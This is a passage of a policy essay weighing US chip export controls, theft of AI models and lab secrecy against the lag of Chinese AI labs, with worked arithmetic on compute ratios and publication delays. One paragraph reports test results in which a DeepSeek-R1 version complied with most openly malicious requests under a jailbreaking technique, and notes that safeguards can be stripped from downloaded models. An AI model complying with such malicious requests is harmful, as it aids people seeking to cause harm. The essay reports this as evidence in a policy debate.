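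So far, the gap in chips has apparently grown severalfold while the gap in capability has stayed the same or shrunk. Amodei put DeepSeek-V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and the main Chinese models of mid-2026 trailed by 4.4 to 8.6 months.

Anthropic says Chinese labs kept up by renting and smuggling chips and by distilling American models. (Amodei had deliberately taken no position on distillation in 2025.) The paper argues that closing these channels could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", but the upper end looks too high. For a 24-month lead, the leader would need 225 times the follower's effective compute at the slower growth rate, or 2,500 times at the faster one. The study Anthropic cites projects that under stricter rules the United States would have only about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which would give it a lead of seven to eleven months.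 The gap between individual labs may be larger. At Liang's twentyfold gap, and with no distillation, a follower would trail by nine to thirteen months.

Getting from there to two years would also require the extra chips to lead to better methods. Anthropic expects they will, because it sees algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute".

### Theft

A single theft could also defeat chip controls. *Situational Awareness* describes how a state could steal an AI system that can do AI research, use it to build better ones, and wipe out whatever lead the United States had. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to Amodei's essay. If China could steal the first such models almost immediately, the United States wouldn't be the only country with the technology, even if China lacked the chips to train one.

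One reply was that a thief might still have too few chips to run the model at a competitive scale. That works well for a company that wants to serve millions of customers or run a huge number of automated researchers, but poorly for an attacker who needs a few hundred copies to look for software vulnerabilities.

An average lag therefore doesn't capture the value of security against theft, which may make no difference for years and then become decisive within a week. It is unclear whether anyone can provide that security against a determined state. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* asks whether a government project on the scale of the wartime atomic programme could, and says it would need a level of security "never seen before". Aschenbrenner also thought that private companies couldn't do it without the government.

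### Huawei's protected market

The main objection to chip controls is that they speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips. Huang made this argument in December 2026, according to EconoTimes, and told the Senate that the United States benefits most when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology.

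Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips long before the controls, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. It also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The falling percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. If Nvidia's output triples in a year, Huawei can grow by half and still see its share fall from 4% to 2%. The figures show that Huawei won't catch up soon, but not whether it would have grown more slowly without the controls.

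Beijing mostly kept the H200 out of China after Washington allowed its sale, so Huawei would have had a protected market even without US controls on that chip. The controls may still have convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, and if so, lifting them now won't undo that effect.

### The case for publishing

Niels Bohr told his fellow physicists in 1939 that secrecy must never enter physics. He lost that argument, but many AI researchers hold a similar view, both on principle and because more people can find a model's faults if outsiders can see how it works. Mark Zuckerberg made this practical argument in 2024 for releasing Meta's models openly, as Epoch AI recall, though Meta later held back some of its best ones. Huang told the Senate that open models "can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security".

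Open-weight models and published methods help different kinds of research. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour mainly requires its parameters, while explaining that behaviour also requires knowing how the lab trained the model. Buck valued information about training most, so its absence presumably hinders outside safety researchers a good deal.

For some methods, a lab could publish its safety research and keep its efficiency tricks to itself, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most important method so far. People compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, which makes it both better behaved and far more useful. If the inventors had kept the method secret, every other lab would have had more trouble making its models behave. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of a secret that would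 have greatly helped an adversary who got it early. They take no side on whether spreading such methods is good for society, and call the question "highly contested".

Anthropic points to the risks of openness. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In CAISI's tests, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. These are good reasons to be careful about releasing powerful models, but they don't settle whether a lab should publish a paper on training methods. Access to a published safety method might even have lowered DeepSeek's compliance rate.

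### When the restrictions reinforce each other

The lag formula adds the delays from chips and know-how. The actual delay can be longer than their sum, because rediscovering a secret takes compute.

In the earlier example, a lab with 2,000 chips is searching for the one method in ten that works. Secrecy alone delays it by 20 days. If the leader publishes, halving the lab's chips causes no delay, because the lab has only one test to run. The two restrictions together delay it by 45 days.

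So secrets are worth more against a lab that is short of chips, at least when finding them takes large tests.

Chip controls also reduce what a follower gains from copying, since using a stolen recipe takes compute and, as Anthropic notes, so does distillation.

### When they undercut each other

A shortage of chips gives a follower more reason to look for efficient methods. If it publishes them, the leaders can use them on many more chips. Amodei expected American labs to adopt whatever DeepSeek had discovered that they didn't already know. He didn't think export controls had driven DeepSeek's inventions, but Brookings did, and thought the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI.

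If Brookings is right and controls lead a follower to find and publish a method that doubles everybody's efficiency, the lag between leader and follower stays the same, but both are two to three months further on than they would have been. This does no harm if the only goal is to keep the United States ahead, but the controls have backfired if the goal is to slow AI development.

Leading labs that publish nothing have benefited from followers that publish a lot, but that may not last. Anthropic says that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models proprietary. If these labs also stop describing their methods, American labs and everyone else will lose a free source of ideas.

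### Whether the leaders slow down too

Chip controls widen the lead by holding other labs back without slowing the leaders, and they may slightly speed up progress at the frontier by leaving more chips for American labs. Secrecy slows the leaders too, because they also withhold methods from each other.

Suppose three leading labs each discover a third of all new methods, and a follower discovers none. If the leaders stop publishing and every method takes six months to reach anyone else, the follower ends up 2.4 months behind where it would have been. But each leader also gets two-thirds of the methods late, which sets it back 1.6 months, so its lead over the follower grows by less than a month. If the leaders learn each other's methods in two months, which is plausible when they keep hiring each other's staff, each loses only about two weeks and the lead grows by 1.9 months.

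People who worry about safety often want a lead so that the leaders have time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while one or two months would give none. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would push labs to release models without proper testing. The argument works only if the leaders use the time for safety work. Amodei's essay also describes using a lead to have AI systems build smarter AI systems until the advantage becomes durable.

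If the leaders did stop for a while, the value of each restriction would depend on where followers get their progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a diffusion model in which the follower is 8 points behind on the index and gains 14 points a year. If 13 of those points come from its own work and 1 from the leader, it catches up with a paused leader in about seven months. Blocking all leaks would delay that by only a week, while cutting the follower's own research by a third, as a chip shortage might, would delay it by more than three months.

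A follower that gains only 6 points a year from its own research and learns the other 8 from the leader takes ten months to catch up. Cutting its research by a third adds three months here too, but blocking the leaks adds six. If the leader only halves its speed, this follower never quite catches up, because its own research is still slower than the leader's.

The model assumes that research proceeds at a steady pace whatever the leader does, so its figures in months are illustrative. A pause in publication also tends to show whether a follower depended on copying, since a lab that did will soon run out of new things to copy.

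Neither restriction addresses competition among American companies. The best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within four months of each other in May 2026. A two-year lead over China wouldn't make it any safer for one of these companies to pause alone, because the other three could buy all the chips they wanted and hire its researchers.
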